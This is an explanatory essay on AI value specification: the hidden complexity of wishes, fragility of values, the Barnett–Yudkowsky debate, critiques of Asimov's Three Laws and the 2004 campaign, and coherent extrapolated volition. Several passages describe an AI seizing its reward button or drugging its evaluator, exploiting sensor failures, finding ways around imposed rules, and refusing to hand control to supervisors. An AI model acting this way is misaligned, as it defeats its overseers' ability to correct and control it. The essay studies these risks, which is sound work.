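One commenter disagreed that the match has to be complete. Suppose someone wishes for a long life, and the genie must choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. The genie may choose wrongly, but the wisher would hardly mind. He would mind very much if it turned him into a fungal colony, but that mistake is easy to foresee. So his preferences tend to be hardest to work out when an error would harm him least. Another commenter argued that "nearly safe" genies must be far more common than perfectly safe ones and are a better target.

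This is a reasonable correction to "entire". The genie could leave out the fine detail of someone's preferences, but it would still need all the values that distinguish the long life a person wants from survival as a fungal colony.

Other readers looked for a shorter wish that would cover everything the wisher values. One suggested asking for any outcome after which the wisher says, without being coerced, "thanks genie, great job." Someone replied that defining coercion is an enormous task. Another reader thought the genie needn't share the wisher's values if it wants to give him what he is really wishing for. This is close to the "Do What I Mean" instruction, and it helps only if the genie wants to do that.

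### Complexity as description length

Yudkowsky meant the parable to support a claim about how long a description of a person's judgements would be. The *Kolmogorov complexity*, or algorithmic complexity, of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the full list can produce them. Yudkowsky accepted that a person's judgements have a finite description, since a brain is finite, but he didn't expect it to be short.

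*Complexity of value*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, defines the claim more carefully. According to the entry, an AI that must do the right thing without further information from humans would need goals that contain a large amount of data. With that restriction, the claim doesn't rule out a short program that tells an AI to study people and work out what they want. The entry calls such a plan "meta", and extrapolated volition is one example.

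The entry illustrates the amount of data with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Some of these may look like means to others. Freedom, for example, might matter only because a little more of it often makes a person a little happier. The entry tests this idea with a hypothetical powerful machine whose only goal is happiness. The machine would have better methods than giving people freedom, such as making a great many brains and setting them to maximum happiness. People who object to that outcome must care about something besides happiness.

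The entry also argues from counting that most long strings cannot be compressed, since fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes have a description of 990 bytes. The true fraction is far smaller, because each extra byte multiplies the number of possible strings by 256. Strings of 1,000 bytes therefore outnumber those of 990 bytes by 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, to 1.

But this count covers strings in general, and human values aren't a string drawn at random. The digits of pi also look random, yet a short program can print them. The count is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims to have found a simple formula for everything people want, but whether such a formula exists depends on how people came to have their values.

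Using program length alone is also a problem, because a fairly short program might simulate whole evolutionary histories until it found a species like ours, then read off what that species wants. Strictly speaking, our values would then have a short description. The entry therefore restricts the claim to methods people could actually use. The simulation would need an absurd amount of computing power, and it would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species.

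The ability to learn facts seems to carry over to new subjects. Natural selection made our ancestors good at questions such as where to find fruit, and their descendants worked out how the planets move. The entry attributes this to a simple core, roughly a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. If ethics has no such core, an AI that learns to behave well in some situations may behave badly in a very different one, even though its knowledge carries over well.

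### Why people value so many things

Yudkowsky had given an evolutionary account in *Thou Art Godshatter*, eleven days before the wishes post. Natural selection favours genes solely according to how many copies of them end up in later generations. It could in principle have produced creatures who wanted only to spread their genes. They would eat because they knew that reproduction required food, stop eating sweets as soon as sweets harmed their chances of reproducing, and have no use for condoms.

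His explanation for why we are not like this goes as follows:

1. Early animals could not reason from what they did today to how many descendants they would have. A brain couldn't work out that fatty food in autumn would help its owner survive the winter and mate in spring.
2. Selection therefore gave them rewards for nearby things that had usually gone along with reproduction. An apple tasted good, and the animal only had to learn how to get more apples.
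3. Different parts of life needed different rewards, so animals came to want food, sex, allies, status and much else.
4. When human ancestors became able to plan ahead, they used this ability to get the rewards they already wanted. Selection had no way to rewrite the whole system around its original criterion.

People therefore still want things that no longer help them reproduce. They use birth control and listen to recordings of Bach. Yudkowsky described the result as "a thousand shards of desire" and said he was glad of it.

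This explains well why human wants don't reduce to reproduction, and makes it unlikely that they reduce to any other single thing. It doesn't show how long a description of those wants would be. Several wants might share the same mechanisms, and people also learn much of what they value from those around them. If a general way of learning produces many of our values, the learning rule may be short even though the values are not, but an AI would still need access to what people learned from.

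People's wants also conflict. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's later posts pointed out that evolution had no need to make our values consistent, and that moral progress often comes from noticing a conflict between them. A complete record of what people want now would include these conflicts, and someone would have to decide how to resolve them.

### Complexity and fragility

The complexity of a goal is how much it has to contain, and its *fragility* is how much goes wrong if part of it is missing. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile in *Value is Fragile* (January 2009). He imagined a mind that has almost all of our values but lacks our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It would find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time.

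He gave two more examples. In one, a mind has the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. In the other, a mind makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. He said he didn't know whether the second case was possible.

The Alignment Forum's entry, also titled *Complexity of value*, illustrates fragility with a phone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90% similar to their friend. A phone number is fragile even though it is short, while a large photograph takes a lot of data to describe but stays recognisable with 5% of its pixels missing. Showing that human values are complex therefore doesn't show that they are fragile.

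A simple model, again only an illustration, shows what the dispute depends on. Let a future have twenty features, each scored from 0 to 1. If its total value is the average of the scores,

V = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20,

then losing one feature completely costs 5%. If its value is the product,

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₂₀,

then losing one feature leaves nothing. Yudkowsky claimed that some features of value work like the product. He did not claim that all of them do.

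Consciousness is his best example, because if nobody experiences anything, it is hard to see what would make up for that. Boredom is a less clear example, because the best possible experience replayed forever might still be worth something to whoever is having it. Many people would call that future a terrible waste but not worthless.

The examples also assume that one agent gets its way everywhere. A commenter agreed that a badly chosen goal, pursued relentlessly, would probably produce a dull universe. But he thought an agent could pursue a goal that relentlessly only if it gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Competing agents would limit one another, although humans might not be among the survivors.

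Another reader said that any successful mind would need something like boredom, because one that never explores will miss better options. Yudkowsky had already answered in the post that an AI might explore as much as is useful and then repeat the best thing it had found. Human boredom, by contrast, makes people want novelty for its own sake. The reader's argument still gives some reason to expect an AI to vary what it does while it has something left to learn.

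Another objection is that if a small difference in values can ruin the future, a future built on other people's values might horrify us too. One commenter expected this even from a combination of everyone's values. Another participant answered that the horror would not last long, and that a human brain can't judge an entire future. This answer makes the claim of fragility harder to test, since we would have to separate futures that merely shock us from those that have lost something of value.

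### Predicting, specifying and holding values

Yudkowsky had written about a device that knows nothing, but by 2023 people were talking to systems that could explain what was wrong with exploding the building. Whether this counts against the parable depends on which of three claims one has in mind:

| Claim | In the burning building |
| --- | --- |
| An AI can *predict* our values | It can tell that the son would hate the explosion |
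| We can *specify* our values | The son can give the machine a rule that scores a rescue above the explosion |
| We can make an AI *hold* our values | The machine chooses what to do by that rule |

An AI could predict our values perfectly without acting on them, as a skilled con man does with his victims' values. We could also write down a good rule and not know how to make a machine act on it.

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that specification had turned out easier than some people at MIRI had expected, and that they should say so. He named Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. GPT-4, a language model by OpenAI, seemed to follow directions and keep to moral limits fairly well. It could also tell people in plain text whether an outcome was good or bad, almost as reliably as an average person. Barnett thought such a model's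 answers could soon serve as an adequate "human value function", a rule that scores any outcome.

He warned at the top that he was *not* accusing MIRI of having thought AIs would fail to understand human values. He also said that his argument didn't solve the problem of making an AI care about them. He thought the change was that people could now access the model's judgements and use them. Builders can't use a model's knowledge of right and wrong if its outputs don't reveal it.

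Some critics replied that people had always been able to get such judgements from other people. If answering questions about wishes as a human would solved the problem, the son in the story could have asked a neighbour. Barnett's critics also used "human values" to mean what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for much longer, which can't be learned from the answers GPT-4 or a passer-by gives when asked.

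However, a machine comparing millions of plans can use a model to evaluate every one, which a neighbour couldn't do. That makes the model useful as part of a specification even if its judgments are no better than a person's.

### The 2024 note

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note above the original post. He wrote that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting human values. He pointed out that the story is about the complexity of human values, not about an AI, and that this complexity matters because it affects what one has to get a superintelligence to *want*.

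The early texts support Yudkowsky's account of what he predicted. In the 2008 chapter he argued that an AI might know exactly what its builders meant and do something else. But Barnett was right to read the wishes post as describing a problem of specification, because it shows a son trying and failing to write down what he wants.

The two men then argued in the comments. Barnett called the son's difficulty an outer alignment problem and said that language models had made it look easier. Yudkowsky rejected the term, which someone else had invented years after the post. He said his point was only that simple physical conditions, such as distance from a building, don't express what people want. Barnett agreed with that but objected to the larger argument about AI that people had built on the parable.

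Barnett and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a good value function would help. Barnett thought it would replace the hard problem of making an AI care about something complicated with the easier one of making it care about the output of one particular function. Yudkowsky answered that a function has to exist as something physical. If it is a person pressing a button, the AI may get the same output by drugging the person or seizing the button.

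Suppose the son using the Outcome Pump replaces his distance rule with a language model that reads a description of each future and scores it. The model gives the explosion a very low score, so the Pump avoids it. But the Pump now favours whatever gets the highest score, including futures in which its sensors fail and the model reads a false description. Whether the Pump produces such a future depends on how likely these failures are compared with a real rescue, as in the earlier calculation.

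Barnett was more hopeful that people could keep control of the scoring. He argued that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and that people could use other AI tools without goals of their own to help them check. This is plausible for plans that people can understand, but checking gives less protection against the kind of plan Yudkowsky feared, which nobody would have thought of.

### What complexity adds to the difficulty

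In another exchange in the comments, participants discussed whether the complexity of human values supports the argument that AI is dangerous. One argued that an AI is unlikely to share our goals because builders don't know how to steer an AI's goals and complicated goals rarely arise by chance.

A second participant replied that builders without any control over the goal would fail even if our values were simple. If a goal takes N bits to describe and each bit is set at random, the chance of getting it right is 1 in 2ᴺ. For a goal of only 20 bits, that is about one in a million.

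Builders with complete control over an AI's goal would succeed whether the goal was simple or complex, since copying a long file is no harder in principle than copying a short one. Complexity matters when their control is partial. For example, if they can fix 20 bits and the rest fall at random, they will always get a 20-bit goal right, but they will get a 30-bit goal right only once in 1,024 attempts, and a 1,000-byte goal practically never.

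Training does not fix some bits and set the rest at random. The second participant pointed out that people can now fairly easily get machines to compute very complicated functions, including rough versions of human values. Once a machine contains such a function, the further instruction that refers to it might be short. The difficulty would then be making that function determine what the machine does.

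The main disagreement is still about how hard this is. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett granted that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might predict human morality without caring about it. He found it more plausible that its good behaviour was carrying over to new situations as a person's naturally would. He considered this significant evidence, but didn't think it implied that AIs smarter than humans would be easy to align.

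A commenter on the wishes post gave a small example on the other side. Every week for about a year, he asked ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-4, to write a poem that did not rhyme. It kept rhyming, even after he complained, although it could correctly say which words rhymed. An older and much weaker OpenAI model without the same training succeeded on its first attempt. The training had apparently given the newer model an unintended habit of rhyming that its knowledge of rhyme didn't correct.

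These tests show that a model can correctly interpret what someone means, have no evident reason not to comply, and still do something else. A rhyming poem harms nobody, though, and one person's tests of a single habit can't show how models behave in general.

In January 2025 a LessWrong user asked *Is hidden complexity of wishes problem solved*. He believed that language models could by then say how to save a grandmother from a burning house without proposing anything like the explosion. He thought this might be evidence of progress, but not proof. Nobody yet had a robot that could carry her out as safely as a firefighter would.

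## Asimov's Three Laws and the 2004 campaign against them

A wish covers a single request, but people have also tried to write rules that would keep a machine safe whatever anyone asked of it. The most famous are the Three Laws of Robotics by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. All three first appeared together in "Runaround", a short story from 1942. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let a human come to harm.
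2. A robot must obey humans unless this would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself unless this would break the First or Second Law.

In later novels Asimov put a Zeroth Law above these, under which a robot must not harm humanity or let humanity come to harm.

### The laws in Asimov's stories

The robots in the pulp magazines of Asimov's youth usually turned on their makers. Brown (2012), in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death*, quotes him as wanting robots "engineered to meet certain safety standards" like any other machine. Asimov later argued that the laws describe every good tool. A tool should be safe to use, do its job as long as that is safe, and stay in one piece unless the job or someone's safety requires otherwise.

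The laws also gave Asimov plots, because they kept going wrong. In "Liar!", a telepathic robot lies to people to avoid hurting their feelings, and the lies break the heroine's heart. In "Runaround", a robot is ordered into danger and keeps approaching and then retreating to protect itself, until a man puts himself at risk to trigger the First Law, which overrides the conflict.

The Zeroth Law works no better. In *Robots and Empire*, the robot Giskard uses it to justify harming an individual for humanity's sake, but he can't be certain that humanity will benefit, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. Another robot, Daneel, later admits that in practice they could never decide what injures humanity.

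Anyone who objects that the laws fail is agreeing with Asimov's own stories. The think tank Brookings makes this point in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, which calls the laws a plot device.

### Three Laws Unsafe

The Singularity Institute's advance notice, *3 Laws Unsafe* (2004), circulated in May and presented the planned website as a continuation of Asimov's own criticism of the laws. The campaign targeted people who took the laws as a real plan for AI. In November 1999, for example, Ross Finlayson wrote on a mailing list that the laws seemed well-founded to him, though he promised to read Yudkowsky's arguments against them.

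The Institute announced the site on 15 July 2004, the day before the film *I, Robot* opened. In the press release, *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson 2004), the Institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson, called the constraints in the film "extremely dangerous". He contrasted them with the Institute's own aim, a mind that is humane by nature. The Institute promised weekly polls, a blog, a newsletter, a reading list and articles by several unnamed authors.

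Michael Anissimov, the Institute's advocacy director, wrote an essay that year on the difficulty of turning a set of statements into a mind that believes or follows them. Brown reports that Anissimov thought a robot might misapply a law if it didn't understand why the law existed, and might change its rules in unexpected ways as it reprogrammed itself. *Asimov Laws* (2004), an entry that a blog reposted in May, criticizes the laws as too simple, open to different readings, biased towards humans and adversarial.

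The blog Boing Boing and the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, carried the announcement, but in Emerson's own words. Two weeks after the film opened, Salon's *Mean machines* (2004), by Dylan Evans, covered several of the same problems without mentioning the campaign. The academic paper *Beyond Asimov* (2009), by Robin Murphy and David Woods, cites the campaign's site as an attempt to counter what the public expected of robots after the film.

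### What counts as harm

To follow the First Law, a robot has to know what a human is. Evans pointed out that it must not confuse people with chimpanzees, statues or humanoid robots. To follow the Second Law, it has to tell an order from a casual request. It also has to predict the consequences of its own actions and those of everyone nearby.

On the Extropian list, Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, compared the laws with computer code. "And" means the same thing from one version of a programming language to the next, whereas the laws are in human language, which is malleable. Asimov's characters often say that the laws in a robot's brain are mathematical and that the English sentences are only a version for people. Mathematical laws would avoid this problem, but somebody would still have to work out the mathematics.

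Better software can solve the problem of recognising humans, but defining harm is harder because it depends on values. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky asked whether a doctor is unfriendly if he gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has requested it with full information. He understood why people want an absolute ban on killing, since someone might misuse any exception. But an absolute ban would also forbid the injection this patient requested.

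The demand for a definition goes too far, though. Doctors and judges use the word "harm" every day without an exact definition, and a machine with equally good judgement could follow the First Law about as well as they could. The argument is a good one against anyone who hopes to write the law in a few lines of code.

### A strict ranking

Evans acknowledged that ranking the laws by priority rules out conflicts between them. But he pointed out that the First Law has no limit on distance, so a robot in the Arctic might reason that it could save a starving child by carrying food to Africa. If it stays where it is, it lets a human come to harm.

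Combined with a strict ranking, this can give absurd results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's owner has ordered it to stay and record temperatures. It has three options:

| Action | Chance that the child dies | Obeys the order | Robot survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay and record temperatures | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Carry food by a safe route | 40% | No | Yes |
| Carry food by a slightly faster route that wrecks the robot | 39.9999% | No | No |

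Most people would forgive the robot for leaving its post to save a child. But a strict ranking of the Three Laws would also make it destroy itself to reduce the risk to a human by one in a million. The robot compares its options by harm alone, and considers orders only if the harm is exactly equal. Two options almost never carry exactly the same risk to every human on Earth, so the Second and Third Laws would almost never affect what the robot does.

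One could fix this with weights. If preventing a certain death is worth 1,000 points and obeying an order is worth 1, the robot disobeys only when doing so cuts the chance of a death by more than 1/1,000. Asimov's robots seem to work more like this. Under a strict ranking, the robot in "Runaround" would have walked straight into danger, because orders outrank self-protection. Instead it goes back and forth, because its distance from the danger changes which consideration is stronger. Weights avoid the absurd result, but somebody has to choose them by deciding how much each thing matters.

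Ranking the laws also doesn't help when the First Law conflicts with itself. Evans imagined a robot guarding a terrorist who has hidden a time bomb. If the robot tortures him, it injures a human, and if it doesn't, it lets others die. The law forbids both choices if it is read as a prohibition, but if it is read as an instruction to minimise harm, it may require torture, which many people would reject.

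Limiting the First Law to the robot's surroundings would keep the Arctic robot at its post, but Asimov had already described a similar failure at close range. In "Little Lost Robot", people work near radiation that is safe for them over short periods but ruins robots. The robots keep rushing in to rescue them and are destroyed. The makers then delete the First Law's clause about inaction, so that the modified robots only have to avoid harming anyone themselves.

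### Prohibitions without good aims

That repair creates a new danger. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Dropping the weight would be harmless while the robot could still catch it, and letting it fall would be only inaction. The robot could kill a person without breaking its law, because the law never gave it any concern for people.

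Yudkowsky illustrated the alternative with a scene from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*. A golem, a clay servant ruled by written words in its head, gains ownership of itself. The words vanish, and "Thou Shalt Not" is replaced by "I Will Not". Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would refuse to hurt people for the same reason a kind person does. Hibbard also rejected laws and proposed giving machines an unconditional love for humans.

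This objection is only partly fair to Asimov's original laws. The First Law's clause about inaction requires a robot to rescue people, and the Second Law gives it the aims of whoever is giving the orders. But the laws contain no idea of good beyond safety and obedience, and people value far more than avoiding injury. A robot that took the First Law seriously might lock everyone indoors and refuse orders to open the door, because the Second Law excludes orders that conflict with the First.

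Prohibitions also have the advantage, left out of the Institute's argument, that a machine with nothing else can satisfy them all by doing nothing. A machine with a positive aim has to act to achieve it, so if the aim is slightly wrong, the machine will work hard at the wrong thing.

### The adversarial attitude

In 2001, Yudkowsky objected mainly to what Asimov's laws assume. He used the term *adversarial attitude* for the beliefs that lead people to expect a hostile, humanlike AI and to plan for restraining it. The laws fit that attitude because they would control an unFriendly will instead of creating a Friendly one.

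Yudkowsky thought this made designs worse in a predictable way. If the builders enforce a rule that the AI regards as a mistake, they need a safeguard to stop the AI from removing the rule, and another to protect that safeguard. He granted in a footnote that this need not go on forever, because the last layer can protect itself. But whenever the AI learns to think about ethics in a new way, it may find a new way around the rule, which the builders must then block. They end up preferring a stupid AI, because every new ability threatens the rule. He called this the "Adversarial Swamp".

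He still wanted safeguards. Stray radiation can flip a bit in memory, and programmers make errors, so an AI that wants to stay Friendly has its own reasons to want protection against both. He thought the builders could explain this to a young AI and ask for its help. Such a safeguard differs from a restraint because the AI would put it back if someone deleted it.

Stories about the Devil's Contract, in which a wish or order comes true to the letter and ruins the person who made it, belong to the same attitude. Yudkowsky pictured the possible readings of a wish as a region of space. Near the centre are the readings that fit both its letter and its spirit, and at the edges are those that fit only the letter. He described two ways of ending up at the edge:

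- In the *diabolic* version, the servant resents its orders and picks a reading that suits its own wishes, like a djinn who turns a man asking for long life into a tortoise.
- In the *golemic* version, the servant can't tell good readings from bad ones and picks more or less at random, like a golem who polishes the dishes until they are as thin as paper.

He considered the stories "mostly anthropomorphic". People who decide to cross the street do not worry that they will misread "crossing" as paving it over. Minds can evidently interpret their own wishes without trouble, so he wanted the AI to form its own wishes instead of receiving them as orders.

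He was right that resentment would not appear by itself. But the street example is about a person's own wish, and the difficulty is getting someone else's wish into a machine. His later examples also suggest that "mostly" was too strong. The Outcome Pump has no mind and still grants wishes literally. The AI that makes molecular smiley faces may understand its builders perfectly, so it is neither a resentful djinn nor a confused golem. In 2001 he did mention in passing that an AI might have an unforeseen tendency that wasn't humanlike, and said this possibility appeared in the better stories.

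An AI with a wrong goal can also oppose a rule without any wish to rebel, because the rule gets in the way of the goal. People who want restraints are then guarding against a real danger. But the laws are still inadequate, because if the machine is cleverer than the people who wrote its rules, it will probably find a way around them. Yudkowsky's warning about the swamp fully applies in that case.

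### Critics from engineering

The information systems researcher Roger Clarke had examined the laws a decade before the campaign. His *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993) treats the stories as a thought experiment about the consequences of a design. He noted that the Second Law makes robots slaves to humans. He also thought the laws arguably incomplete, because they take no account of plants or animals. For example, a robot ordered to clear a forest could kill every animal there without breaking a law, as long as no human came to harm. Tighter control would not help, because the robot would already be obeying the laws perfectly.

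Murphy and Woods moved the responsibility from robots to people. Asimov's laws rely on the robot to judge which law takes priority and what counts as helpful or harmful. Brown summarises the three laws that Murphy and Woods proposed instead:

1. People who deploy a robot must make sure that the robot and its operators together meet high safety and ethical standards.
2. A robot must obey appropriate commands, but only from a limited number of people.
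3. A robot must protect itself, but only after handing over to humans whatever it is controlling, such as a moving bus.

Murphy came to the subject from rescue robotics, where some people operate the robot and others wait for it. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post for the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, she explained that others were taking Asimov's laws seriously as a framework for how humans and robots should interact, and that the hate mail had already started. Woods complained in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that popular culture had always been "anti-people, pro-robot".

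Their laws avoid most of the trouble with defining harm, because people make the difficult judgements. This approach suits a robot that people supervise and can take over from. It offers little protection against the kind of AI that worried the Singularity Institute, which would think faster than its supervisors and might have reasons not to hand over control.

### Rules for machines that can read

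In 2004 Evans could say that AI was far from being able to tell an order from a request. Developers can now write principles in plain English and train a language model to follow them, which changes how strong the older arguments are.

It most weakens the argument about harm. A model that judges outcomes roughly as people do, as Barnett believed GPT-4 could, doesn't need a definition of harm. But it will still encounter cases like the doctor's, where people disagree about what harm is.

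Being able to instruct a model in ordinary language helps with the ranking problem only if the instructions are better than a ranking. The Arctic robot goes to Africa because it understands the First Law very well. In ordinary language, authors can tell a model to weigh considerations, stay within its task and use common sense. A model that stays at its post for those reasons is no longer applying the laws in strict order.

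Written principles can also include positive aims and the reasons for each rule. This addresses Anissimov's worry that a robot could misapply a law because it doesn't know the law's purpose, but stating an aim clearly doesn't correct it if it's wrong.

A model can understand a rule and still break it, as ChatGPT did with its rhyming poems. It remains an open question whether training makes a principle one of the model's aims or only adds a habit on top of other aims, and the two can look the same in ordinary use. Yudkowsky's remark about deleted safeguards suggests one way to look for a difference, which is to remove the rule and see whether the model would put it back.

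## Failures of value specification in the 2004 volition proposal

Anyone who writes rules for an AI has to decide what the AI should value, and may decide wrongly. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), was to have the AI instead predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on those wishes where they agree.

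### Three tasks

Yudkowsky divided the Friendly AI problem into three tasks, from the easiest in theory to the hardest:

1. Keep a well-specified goal stable while the AI rewrites itself. He called this "relatively straightforward" in theory.
2. Choose something good for the AI to do.
3. Design a framework for the goal that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity.

An AI built around a reward button that fills the solar system with ever larger numbers representing its total reward is a failure at the third task. CEV addresses only the second, choosing what the AI should do. Yudkowsky worried that people would argue about this choice instead of doing the harder work, so he announced that speculating on SL4 about what CEV would produce would cost $10 for 48 hours, or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. He still thought the choice mattered, because most successful revolutions go on to wreak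 havoc, and a team that solves the technical problems can fail in the same way.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) doubted that it would be easy to prove that an AI's goal is stable. He objected that such a proof needs a formal mathematical system, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that such a system, if consistent, leaves some true statements unprovable. But the theorem doesn't show that the stability of a particular AI's goal is one of those statements, so the builders could look for a design that allows a proof.

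### From decisions to volitions

Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's *decision* is box A and his *volition* is box B.

For harder questions, the AI has to imagine a Fred who knows more about the boxes and has also had longer to think, become more like the person he wants to be, and grown up further in the company of other people.

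In Yudkowsky's main example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It predicts that if Fred grew in that direction, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore didn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

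The AI must not treat volition as a want to be satisfied, because it could then change people to make their wants easy to satisfy. In a June 2004 message to SL4, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI should ask what extrapolated humankind would *decide*. It would treat its own choices as an approximation to those decisions, including any decision to replace the AI.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky named three measures of how an extrapolation can go wrong, and expected to replace them once he had a better theory:

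- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict each other.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and how uncertain the steps leading to it are.

Fred's plan to kill Steve can illustrate all three. Suppose the AI predicts a hundred ways Fred might develop, depending on his friends and his luck (the numbers here are invented). The spread is low if he rejects the killing in 97 of them, but if he rejects it in only 55, the spread is high and the AI can't predict what he would want.

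Fred's present wishes are muddled because he wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that nobody should kill out of hatred. Growing up may remove this contradiction. Some muddle remains if the later Fred would regret either killing Steve or sparing him.

Yudkowsky judged the distance medium, meaning Fred would need a lot of education and argument before the answer seemed obvious to him. The diamond is a short-distance case, since Fred would agree as soon as someone told him where it was. At long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

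In the first version of the proposal, spread, muddle and distance weaken the case for doing something faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thought this was a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill their lives with cheesecake.

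Yudkowsky also didn't want a simple majority vote. Under his proposal, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

Yudkowsky soon decided that he had confused two purposes. The rules about influence might suit a permanent world, which he called a "Nice Place to Live", but he meant CEV to be an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure for asking humanity what should come next. If that procedure always requires compromise, people have to compromise even to remove the requirement, and may be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He left the old rules in the text with the comment "This essay is already obsolete!" and added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

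### Ways of choosing the wrong goal

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) was meant to avoid several mistakes, beginning with literal obedience. Yudkowsky imagined a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, then grants it when he insists. He saw little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him. But he thought people should not overrule their friends' choices, because humans are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thought the friend's decision should stand.

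A fixed list of commandments fails for a different reason. Suppose human psychology contained 245 drives and we could write what people care about as

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x).

Programmers who write ten commandments give the AI, at best, slightly wrong copies of the first ten terms and leave out the other 235. The robots in the story "With Folded Hands", for example, protect people but care nothing for their liberty. The list also provides no way out if the programmers were wrong, much like an AI programmed to introduce communism.

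The programmers could also impose their own morality without writing a list. Yudkowsky pointed out that people had recently accepted racially segregated buses, and that later generations may be as appalled by something we consider normal as we are by those buses. He refused to add even a bill of rights, guessing that he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

Christian Rovner, a questioner, feared that the proposal might let a majority coerce everyone else. One alternative is to give each person their own wish. Yudkowsky answered that a collective procedure can later choose individual freedom, whereas giving out individual wishes leaves nobody able to change how individuals affect each other. He also worried about infants, because nothing in the mind of a six-month-old aims at becoming an adult. An AI that followed only the infant's volition might turn it into something other than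 an adult.

The last mistake is to give people a reason to fight over the initial dynamic. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are competent and afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. The American would ignore any advice to obey the Qur'an, but he might agree to distrust his present self and include the whole world in the extrapolation. The al-Qaeda programmers then realise that they should follow this advice too.

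Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of CEV, compares disagreement over an AI's values to two scientists disagreeing about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI with the other's number built in, but both can accept an AI that learns the mass from experiments. It is easier for them to agree on such an AI before it has announced its answer.

The argument persuades only people who admit they might be wrong. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether even the cautious projects would still find something to fight over. Hibbard thought the approach ignored politics. If CEV produced no answer and shut down, that wouldn't stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by another method. Hibbard also expected the US government to take over a successful project, and recalled that it had suppressed the work of George Davida, a professor who tried to patent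 an encryption device in 1977.

### The last judge and the other checks

The simplest check is for a young AI to stop if spread and muddle make the extrapolation too chaotic. It should then leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down. Hibbard's objection applies, because a safe shutdown still leaves humanity exposed to less careful projects.

But the AI might also be confident and wrong. Yudkowsky therefore considered a *Last Judge*, one person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. However, the judge might reject a good future because it was unfamiliar. Yudkowsky thought that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and he was certain that something about a good future would horrify us.

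The Arbital entry imagines ancient Greeks in the same position. If they look at the outcome, they may cancel it because it contains too few glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse to look on principle, they may miss a programming error that turns their world into paperclips. Something in the predicted future could also damage the mind of whoever looks at it. One suggestion is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn only the answer.

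Yudkowsky wasn't sure a Last Judge would be necessary. His general rule was that nobody should trust any part of the system until they saw that it worked better than they did.

He also allowed the programmers to stop CEV before its final launch, but not to edit its conclusions. If they disliked the result, they could try another starting point, up to about three times. Choosing among three options gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, whereas sixteen options would give them 4 bits. More attempts would let them keep going until they found a future that suited them. Repeated attempts would also make the check less reliable because, as Arbital warns, the version that finally passes may be the first whose remaining flaws nobody can see.

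### Would people's wishes converge?

Hibbard thought convergence unlikely. A prediction of the future is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and he doubted that a single collective volition would hold across all of them.

Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, and insisted that the AI must not force an answer. But he gave some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes, which better knowledge would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out because each side in a conflict hates the other, while the wishes of people who cared about everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. This supports the hope that kind wishes would prevail, but gives little indication of how many people have them.

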